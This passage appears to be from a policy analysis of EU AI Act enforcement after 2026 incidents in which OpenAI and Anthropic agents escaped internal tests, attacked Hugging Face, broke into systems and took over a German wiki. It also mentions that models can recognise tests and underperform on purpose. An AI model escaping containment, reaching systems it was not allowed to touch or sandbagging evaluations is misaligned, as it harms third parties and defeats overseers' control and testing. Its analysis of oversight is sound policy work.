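It is hard to say which deadline applied to the wiki incident, because the Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. Taking over somebody else's website could count as a cybersecurity breach, but it is hard to call it serious when the wiki had fallen out of use. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it reported "without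 undue delay", as Article 55 requires. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

### Access to Mythos before the powers began

The Commission was already dealing with OpenAI and Anthropic before the incidents became public. In the spring it wanted access to the most capable models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, but could only ask for it. In May, Regnier told reporters that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while exchanges with Anthropic were good but not at a stage where he could speculate about access, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO. TechStory reported that the Commission had by then met Anthropic four or five times.

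The Commission had not decided who would use the access once it came. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, Regnier said it could be the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office, or the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs. In June, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, which supports the Commission's cybersecurity work but does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models. Reports that "the EU" obtained access to Mythos therefore do not mean that the AI Office had examined whether Anthropic complied with the Act.

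The episode also shows that a company's openness is weak evidence of its safety. OpenAI offered access in the same month that one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in reply to a question that from August requests for information "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports her answer and states that 40 of the Office's 140 people worked on AI safety. That is a small team for supervising every advanced model in Europe, though three outsiders learned a good deal about OpenAI's agents in six days.

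### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The powers had begun three weeks earlier. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines had entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The several later dates given in news reports are the days on which the Commission talked about the requests. A spokesman had confirmed them by 26 August, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission's statement of 1 September, covered in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies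 using new AI powers* (2026), led some readers to think that the requests had gone out that day.

Virkkunen said in an interview that the security questions, including those about containing dangerous agents, went to selected developers of the most advanced models, while a separate set of copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Mätzler similarly says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission has not published how many companies received these additional questions. Some developers received no security questions because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

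| Subject | What the Commission wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Security | How the company protects its models and computers, including against theft by people or by other AI systems |
| Outside evaluation | What access evaluators get, and what the company does with their recommendations |
| Monitoring | How the company watches the use of its models after release |
| Copyright | How it complies with copyright rules, including the public summary of training content |

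All four subjects fall under model providers' duties. The security questions are also directly relevant to the summer's incidents, although the Commission presented the requests as a general check.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but a provider that ignores a request about its model risks a fine, even if the request is labelled "simple". Virkkunen later described some of the requests as binding.

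### From questions to possible proceedings

The Commission first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October. The German news agency dpa reported this on 9 October, the date of Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Virkkunen told dpa that both companies and several Chinese ones had to supply information, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is sensible, but the Act does not let her require safety approval before release.

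On the same day, the AI Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the loss of control of models. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists this subject with two others, how well people can monitor models and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen told the panel that the questions about security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). She mentioned the requests again in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, without naming any company.

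It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received their first formal questions in August or in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the incidents to October. But the subjects Virkkunen listed that month match the August questions almost exactly, so some October reports may describe the August requests with the recipients' names added. The two companies may instead have been among those the Commission skipped in August because it was already talking to them. Either month would fit Euronews's report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that the AI Office sent the companies requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

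In November the Commission asked both companies more specific questions, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur that Uuk summarises. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Although the Commission is responsible for supervising the companies, it still had to ask them for the number of incidents more than three months after their announcements.

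Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In October, the summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had said the EU was "investigating" the two companies. That was true in the everyday sense of the word, but the Commission had not announced that it had opened formal proceedings against anyone.

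### The argument that the Act did not apply

The AI Act excludes the research, testing and development of a model before release, and its Article 55 duties on security and incidents apply to providers of models on the market. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters concludes that the attack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Lawyers quoted in the press in October made much the same point about both companies.

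Küsters rightly calls the gap structural, since laboratories carry out the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it. A model that a company never intends to release is even further from the Act's reach, because the Act's duties may never begin. OpenAI's assurance that the prototype was not for sale was therefore its best legal defence.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a channel for reporting such an incident, so he goes too far when he says that there is no clear one. Under the Code of Practice, signatories track and report serious incidents during a model's development as well as after its release, and the Commission has had a template for the reports since November 2025. The two companies may not have had a legal duty to use the channel, however, because the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

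### The arguments that it did

The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

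The Act's research exclusion does not cover real-world testing, but an agent's escape fits the definition of such testing badly. The Act defines it as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. The argument for treating an escape the same way is that a laboratory could not call it research if it deliberately tried out its agent on a stranger's servers, and the stranger is no better off if this happens by accident. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would still have to identify a duty that OpenAI had broken. The duties in Article 55 depend on the release of a model, and an escaped agent has not been supplied to anybody in the course of business.

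The Commission has a stronger case because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The exclusion protects work on a model only until its release, and OpenAI had already released this one. If it was on the EU market by July and carried systemic risk, OpenAI had to assess its risks and report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI could answer that the prototype was the main cause of the attack and that customers never get the version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. However, the Commission's guidelines treat changed versions as the same model, and the Code covers incidents to which a model led "directly or indirectly", so the rules still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol even if the prototype contributed more to the attack.

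The Commission could also rely on the duties OpenAI has for all its released models. Under Article 55, a provider must assess the systemic risks that arise from "the development" of such models, as well as those that arise from their release and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, an argument that seems to rely on the word "development". The duty to protect models against attack could matter too, if the cloud systems that OpenAI's agents entered on 19 July also held models on sale in Europe. OpenAI would reply that a research prototype is not yet a "general-purpose AI model" under the Act, so "development" cannot cover prototypes.

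The Commission raised a different possibility when it told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might constitute placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. This seems the least promising route for a prototype in a cybersecurity test. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as market placement when it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU, and a test of hacking skills doesn't obviously meet either condition. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, said that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

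The Commission probably has a case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, but that case concerns a released model and the company's general risk management. The Commission would find it much harder to show that the prototype alone was subject to the Act.

### How the incidents differ

| | Hugging Face | Claude break-ins | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a released model involved? | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol | Perhaps: Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are commercial models, but their release dates matter | Not publicly known |
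| Did it happen during a test? | Yes | Yes | Not publicly known |
| Is there a link to the EU? | The Commission has asked | The Commission has asked | Yes, a German site |
| Is there serious harm to report? | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Did it happen before fines were possible? | Yes | Yes | The takeover did; the delay in reporting may have continued |

Axios describes Anthropic's incidents as pre-deployment testing. The research exclusion would apply to the Opus 4.7 incident if the company tested the model in April before releasing it, but not if the model was already on sale. The incident with Anthropic's internal research model resembles the one with OpenAI's prototype, except that no released model is known to have taken part.

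The problem in the last row of the table may be the hardest for the Commission. Anthropic's three incidents and the attack on Hugging Face were over before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, although the duties already applied. A company facing a fine would argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that predates this power, and courts take that principle seriously. The Commission could still examine whatever continued into August, such as poor security that the company had not fixed. It could also fine a company for a wrong or misleading answer to a formal request, because the companies gave all their answers to such requests after the power began.

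That gives the wiki some legal importance, even though its 18,000 posts were harmless. OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before 5 September, quite possibly in August. If the takeover counted as a serious incident and OpenAI reported it only after the news broke, the delay could have fallen within the period when fines were possible. The date that Regnier declined to give would help settle this.

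Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, was therefore mistaken when he told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market; he also said that fines were its strongest power. But using Article 93 would have achieved little in this case, because OpenAI had never put the prototype on sale and had deactivated and encrypted it by 28 July.

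The Commission has said that it takes the incidents seriously, that internal use might count as release, and that it is assessing the two companies' replies. As of 6 December it had not announced that either company had broken a rule, and it had not explained how the research exclusion applies to an agent that escapes. If it opened proceedings, it would have to take a position on that question, at least in its preliminary findings, and the companies could then contest that position before the Court of Justice.

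## The gap between checks before release and enforcement after it

The gap between checks and enforcement is the time from the first day a fault in an agent can harm someone to the first day somebody independent of the agent's makers knows about the fault and can order them to fix it. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, eight days after it ended. A fault in an agent on general sale may harm many more people before any authority intervenes.

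Four problems widen the gap. Hardly anyone outside the provider verifies its claims about the agent before release. Authorities usually act only once people are using the agent. The agent changes after its assessment. The authorities also have too few staff. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, doubling the AI Office's staff would not oblige the provider of a recruitment agent to show its documentation to anyone before release.

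### Claims that nobody else has tested

The Madrid company may assess its own recruitment agent, and a laboratory's executives decide whether their model is safe enough to release. Outside evaluators help less than one might hope because, as Burnat and Davidson point out, AI companies can negotiate which data and measures an audit covers and what the auditor may publish.

Burnat and Davidson's economic model shows how much depends on evidence from other sources. The seller of an AI product reduces the probability of harm by an amount e:

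e = (F / k) · (H + Δ)

F is the scale of the penalty, and k measures how steeply the cost of reducing harm rises. H is the seller's exposure to punishment based on evidence from its own openness and its customers' monitoring, and Δ is the exposure that independent audits add. In the numerical example, F and k both equal 1 and the chance of harm starts at 60%. If customers cannot switch supplier at all, they stop monitoring and H falls to 0.18. Without audits, the seller then reduces the chance of harm only to 42%. Audits would have to add at least 0.42 to its exposure for the seller to eliminate that chance.

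On the day before its release, a recruitment agent has no customers who could monitor it, and the law does not require an auditor. An authority could ask for the technical file, but only if it knew that the agent existed and had a reason to look at it.

### Acting once the agent is in use

Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained of the Hugging Face attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them before its announcement, so his complaint may apply only to Parliament. In both accounts, the authorities depended on the company to tell them.

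An authority can learn more by asking questions before anything goes wrong. In May 2026, Christoph contrasted two ways the AI Office could begin, by sending routine requests to every company that had signed the Code of Practice or by waiting for a particular failure. The requests that went to more than 30 companies in August were closer to the first approach, which is encouraging. But a company can describe how it monitors its models without its next model being tested.

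Formal decisions take much longer than requests. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. A laboratory could release several generations of an agent in that time. The Commission can order changes to a model without waiting for a fine, but it still needs enough evidence to defend the order in court.

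### When the agent changes

An agent usually changes after its provider has assessed it. The provider connects new tools, the agent stores notes on earlier tasks in its memory, and the laboratory that develops its underlying model releases new ones. To address such changes, the AI Act requires repeat assessments, monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems.

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid some repeat assessments by planning changes in the original one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider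 determined them in advance and described them in the technical file.

Suppose the Madrid company always rents the newest version of the laboratory's model. When the laboratory replaces that model, the agent keeps the same name, tools and instructions, but all its actions now come from a different model.

| Situation | Must the company repeat the assessment? |
|---|---|
| The file planned for new models and set tests for them, and the new model passes | No |
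| The file did not plan for new models, but tests show that compliance is unaffected | No |
| The file did not plan for new models, and tests show that the agent now treats applicants unfairly | Yes |
| The file did not plan for new models, and nobody repeats the tests | Nobody can tell |
| The agent was on the market before 2 December 2027 | Only if the new model is a significant change in design, in which case it needs its first assessment |

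The company decides for itself which row applies. If it concludes that it needs a new assessment, it carries that out itself too.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the definition of a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in its original assessment, and an agent from before December 2027 never had one. The AI Omnibus explains that further units of the same "type and model" remain exempt as long as the design is unchanged. That works for machines manufactured in identical copies. For an agent, the model could count as the most important part of the design or as a replaceable component. The first reading seems better, because the model determines most of what the agent does.

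The overnight replacement also makes it unclear who is responsible. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, the article could make the laboratory the provider of a recruitment agent it has never seen. A court would more likely hold the Madrid company responsible, because it chose to accept new versions automatically. The company could protect itself by making advance notice of each change a term of the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Since the Omnibus, breaching that paragraph can lead to a fine.

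Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats the same difficulty as a philosophical question about when an object remains the same. He imagines a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many doctors disagree. On Ferrario's test, a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, the standards it has to meet, and the degree to which it meets them. The hospital's system fails this test unless the provider had specified the changes beforehand.

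The test shows that stable accuracy is not enough, but it is too strict as a legal rule because an agent that became safer would also count as a new system and need another assessment. Ferrario's point about copies is more valuable for agents. He argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two versions in use at the same time are the same system. If one customer connects the Madrid company's agent to its email and another to its payroll, and each copy builds up its own memory, a test of one may provide little evidence about the other.

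Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. This post-market monitoring should reveal when a replacement model performs badly, even if the provider did not treat the replacement as a substantial modification. But much of the data belongs to customers. The Commission must publish guidance on the plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for recruitment agents begin.

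Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. Discrimination against job applicants can count as a serious incident, because the definition covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office, which passes the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred.

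In Burnat and Davidson's model, incident reports help because they give the regulator evidence that the seller does not control. Article 73 only partly achieves this, because the provider writes the report. Customers that identify a serious incident must also inform the authority, but they may see too little to recognise one. While investigating, the provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. That rule doesn't bind the laboratory, so it could replace the model again the following night.

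Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the sections on classification, requirements and providers' obligations. But no system counts as high-risk until those sections begin to apply, so for now the two articles require no monitoring or reporting. Providers of agents outside the high-risk category will never have these duties. If the travel agent's provider learned that the agent had paid a hundred fraudulent websites, Article 73 would not require the provider to tell any authority.

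### Too few officials

Two units of the AI Office do most of the enforcement. One deals with regulation and compliance, the other with the risks of the most advanced models. Together they employed 71 people when enforcement began, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Next Web put the unit for advanced models at 36 people in late July. Agence Europe had earlier reported over 40, and the *New York Times* still reported about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

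| Staff | Number |
|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | More than 140 |
| Unit for the most advanced models | 36 to just over 40 |
| Both enforcement units | 71 |
| Both units, if the Commission fills every new post in 2027 | About 111 |
| Pour Demain's recommendation for 2030 | At least 160 |

Even if every member of both units supervised models, the Office would be about 50 people short after the new recruitment. The actual shortfall is larger because the Omnibus also gave the Office many AI systems to supervise.

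Senior posts have been hard to fill. The Office had more than 125 staff when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as adviser.

In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Two months later, the European Parliament and Council required "adequate resources" for the Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the funding depends on later budgets. They also called for enough permanent staff, but the posts Politis describes are contract positions. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has found a breach. The fines go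 into the EU's general budget.

National authorities, which would supervise the Madrid company, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) takes this figure from the European Parliament's think tank. A country may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, so the number of working authorities could be higher. But on 6 August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor and that Danes lacked a way to complain.

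Member states must also report on their authorities' money and staff every two years, starting in August 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The next reports are due in August 2027. If a report shows that an authority cannot do its job, the government will have four months to fix this before the first high-risk rules begin.

### From final tests to the sixth month

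Suppose the Madrid company first sells its agent for recruitment in February 2028, when the high-risk rules apply. The agent scores applicants slightly lower if they have an employment gap, which mainly affects women who have taken parental leave.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Who could know of the fault | Who could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Final tests show a small effect, which the company accepts | The company | The company, or the laboratory by cutting off its model |
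| 1 February | The company signs its declaration and releases the agent | The company, or an authority that asked for the file | The same two, and now national authorities |
| March | Forty firms use the agent | The company, if it compares results across customers | The same, and each firm for itself |
| 12 April | The laboratory replaces the model overnight and the effect triples | Nobody knows the new size until someone repeats the tests | The same |
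| 19 June | The firm in Lyon asks why no parent returning from leave has reached its shortlist | The firm suspects it, and the company can check | The same |
| 26 June | The company compares all its customers and finds discrimination | The company | The same |
| 11 July | Last day to report to the French authority | The company and the authority | The same, but the authority now has a reason to act |
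| 18 July | Last day for the authority to take measures | The same | The same |

If the company uses the full reporting period, the gap lasts 161 days, from the release to 11 July. The authority had the power to intervene throughout but lacked the information. The laboratory could have switched off the model at any time, but it had no reason to study how French accountants choose their staff. The firm in Lyon noticed a problem but could stop only its own use. For most of the period, only the Madrid company had both the knowledge and the power to act, and it would lose money by doing so.

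Each part of the gap could have been shorter. An outside assessor might have objected to the result in January, and if the company had been required to repeat its tests after every new model, it would have found the larger effect in April. If the firm in Lyon had recognised a serious incident on 19 June, the firm itself would have had to inform the authority, about three weeks earlier. The delay also puts evidence at risk. Firms have to keep the agent's logs for only six months, so at the start of August they could delete the logs from its first day.

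### Breast implants and diesel cars

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants with a valid CE marking. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. Between November 1998 and November 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the company's premises eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants, according to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU.

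PIP was filling many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for medical use. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French inspectors found the unapproved gel and the authorities took the implants off the market. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A court in Marseille convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013. The Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps if it has evidence that a product may not comply.

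Volkswagen's diesel cars also had official approval before sale. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests, partly from the movement of the steering wheel, and ran the full exhaust controls only during those tests. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and some emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at up to 40 times the US limit.

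European officials had seen warning signs. In 2011, the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides in normal driving than in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University published similar results for two Volkswagen models in 2014. Yet a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no authority in the EU had searched for software designed to cheat emissions tests before September 2015, although EU law banned it.

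An outside body had examined the implant maker and public authorities had approved the cars, both more demanding checks than a recruitment agent will need. PIP sold something different from what it had described to its assessor, and an agent may also stop matching its technical file once its model is replaced. The cars behaved differently during a test, and AI models can also recognise tests, which is why the Code of Practice tells evaluators to guard against models deliberately underperforming. The surgeons and researchers who first saw the problems had no power to take the products off the market.

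The comparison fails on intent, because Mas and Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive the authorities, while an agent may behave differently in a test even if nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it. In that case, a search for a guilty engineer or a hidden invoice would find nothing. An agent's faults are also harder to measure. A chemist can identify industrial silicone, and a sensor can show whether exhaust gas exceeds a legal limit, but no single reading shows whether an agent is safe.

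In other respects, agents are easier to supervise than implants or cars. A provider that hosts its agent can withdraw it in minutes, whereas removing an implant takes surgery and repairing millions of cars takes years. An agent's actions can also be recorded and reviewed. Weak surveillance of hosted agents would therefore be harder to excuse.

After the two scandals, the EU strengthened surveillance as well as approval. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years. Each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and the Commission can test cars itself. The AI Act sets no minimum number of checks on agents.

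### The case for leaving a gap

Part of the gap is deliberate, for good reasons. If every new model needed an outside certificate, the Madrid company might have to keep a faulty agent on sale for months while a better version waited for approval. Some faults also appear only when many different people use a product. The definition of a substantial modification accounts for this by letting a provider plan improvements in advance and make them without starting again.

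The prospect of an investigation or penalty after release can also give a provider a reason to test its agent properly beforehand. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a penalty that depends on the harm makes the seller more careful even when the evidence on its conduct is weak. Christoph argues that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began to investigate, although it had not yet fined anyone.

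This defence is largely convincing for holiday planners and similar agents, but much weaker if the first serious fault could kill someone.

The diesel case is the strongest evidence against relying on sanctions. Volkswagen paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, but the prospect of such losses had not stopped it from installing the software for years. Its behaviour depended on whether it expected anyone to look. Lighter checks before release therefore require stronger surveillance afterwards, but the AI Office has about 40 people for the most advanced models. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the governing centre-right, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

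The argument that oversight after release makes up for lighter checks before it also fails for recruitment agents that private employers can buy before the high-risk rules begin. These agents are exempt from the monitoring and incident reporting required by Articles 72 and 73, as well as from the conformity assessment. Because a significant change in design ends the exemption, providers also have a reason not to improve the agents once they are in use.

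## Proposals for closing the gap

Four kinds of reform could narrow the gap. An authority could approve agents before sale, independent evaluators could check them from inside the company, the provider's duties could begin before release, or investigators could examine accidents as they do in aviation. Each already exists in some form, though the evidence on how well they work is uneven.

### Approval on the drug model

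In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed regulating general-purpose models much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. A drug company has to submit its plans to the FDA before it tests a new medicine on people, and cannot sell the medicine until the agency has examined the results and approved it. The company bears the burden of proof, so a drug with weak evidence stays off the market even if nobody has shown that it does harm. The institute wanted developers of the most capable models to prove in a similar way that those models are safe. Regulators would examine the evidence themselves, with wide access to the company's information, and industry fees would pay for the work.

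The hypothetical laboratory finishes its evaluation on 28 May 2027 and plans to release its model on 15 June. If an authority had 30 days after the evaluation to decide, it would answer by 27 June and delay the release by up to 12 days, a modest delay for a second opinion. But the FDA aims to decide on most new drugs about ten months after it accepts the application, and a laboratory may well have replaced its model within ten months.

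The FDA's record offers qualified support for requiring approval before release. In 1960 and 1961, its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's evidence inadequate, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere. But the agency also approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

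The analogy with drug approval is weakest for general-purpose agents. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions, and researchers can count how many patients recover in a trial, but an agent for "any office task" has no equivalent of a stated condition. An authority could sensibly approve the Madrid company's agent for ranking job applicants, or decide whether a laboratory has contained a model's ability to attack computer networks, but it could not certify that a general agent is safe for every use.

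American medical device law offers a good way to handle updates. Since 2022, it has let a manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its application. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance, but the provider of a recruitment agent approves its own plan.

### China's gate for public services

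China has required something close to approval since 15 August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China tests the service before it can launch.

A technical standard from 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

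The filing requirement has not stopped the industry. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. During that year, local authorities also registered 105 applications built on models that had already passed, using a simpler procedure. Separating the model's filing from the application's registration would suit the Madrid company, which could rely on the laboratory's filing for the model and register only its own agent.

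It is much harder to tell whether the gate has made anything safer. The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern the content of answers, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A model can pass by producing acceptable answers even if an agent built on it misuses a payment service. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover an agent used only inside a laboratory.

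### A voluntary licence in the United States

The US government reached a similar point in 2026 without passing a law. In June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Participation is formally voluntary. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

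The administration also had other ways to put pressure on developers. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using it. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the ban "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted.

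*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary "in name only". Conner notes that, without the text, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers or whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments. The second question matters in Brussels because the AI Office might one day ask for the same model. The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although nobody can recall them after release.

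The public cannot judge what the American checks found, but they did not cover the agents that caused the summer's worst incident. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert about those agents on 27 June, the day after the company confirmed the restricted release of GPT-5.6. While the problem was developing inside OpenAI, the government was controlling who else could use the model.

### Who controls the gate

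The risk of political abuse is a better argument against requiring approval than the risk of delay. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any power to hold back models will "inevitably become a tool of political power". It would rather have companies share their models voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2024.

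The withdrawal of Fable 5 illustrates that fear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively attributes the decision to a report from Amazon that someone could bypass the model's safeguards. The decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The government was already quarrelling with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it had acted for safety or out of dislike for the company.

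But this happened without a licensing law, and so without the published criteria, deadline, written reasons and appeal to a court that a good one would contain. Politicians got involved even though the approval process had no basis in statute. A statute isn't enough either. China's approval process has a legal basis and published tests, but it still serves censorship. The case for approval therefore depends on narrow criteria about physical and financial harm, and on judges who can overrule the authority. Europe has such judges, but it has not yet agreed on criteria precise enough for them to apply to a general-purpose agent.

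### Evaluators inside the company

An authority that approves models needs evidence it can trust, and companies hold nearly all of it. The second reform would place independent evaluators inside those companies. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

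Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research examines whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reviews OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) therefore compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

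Evaluators have tested finished models for years. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to METR's list of its work, and in July agents running on that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught such incidents, because they arise earlier in development. An evaluator who receives only the model also cannot examine the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs, and much of the danger depends on those procedures.

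### Who decides what the public learns

The agreements differ a good deal in what they let evaluators see and say:

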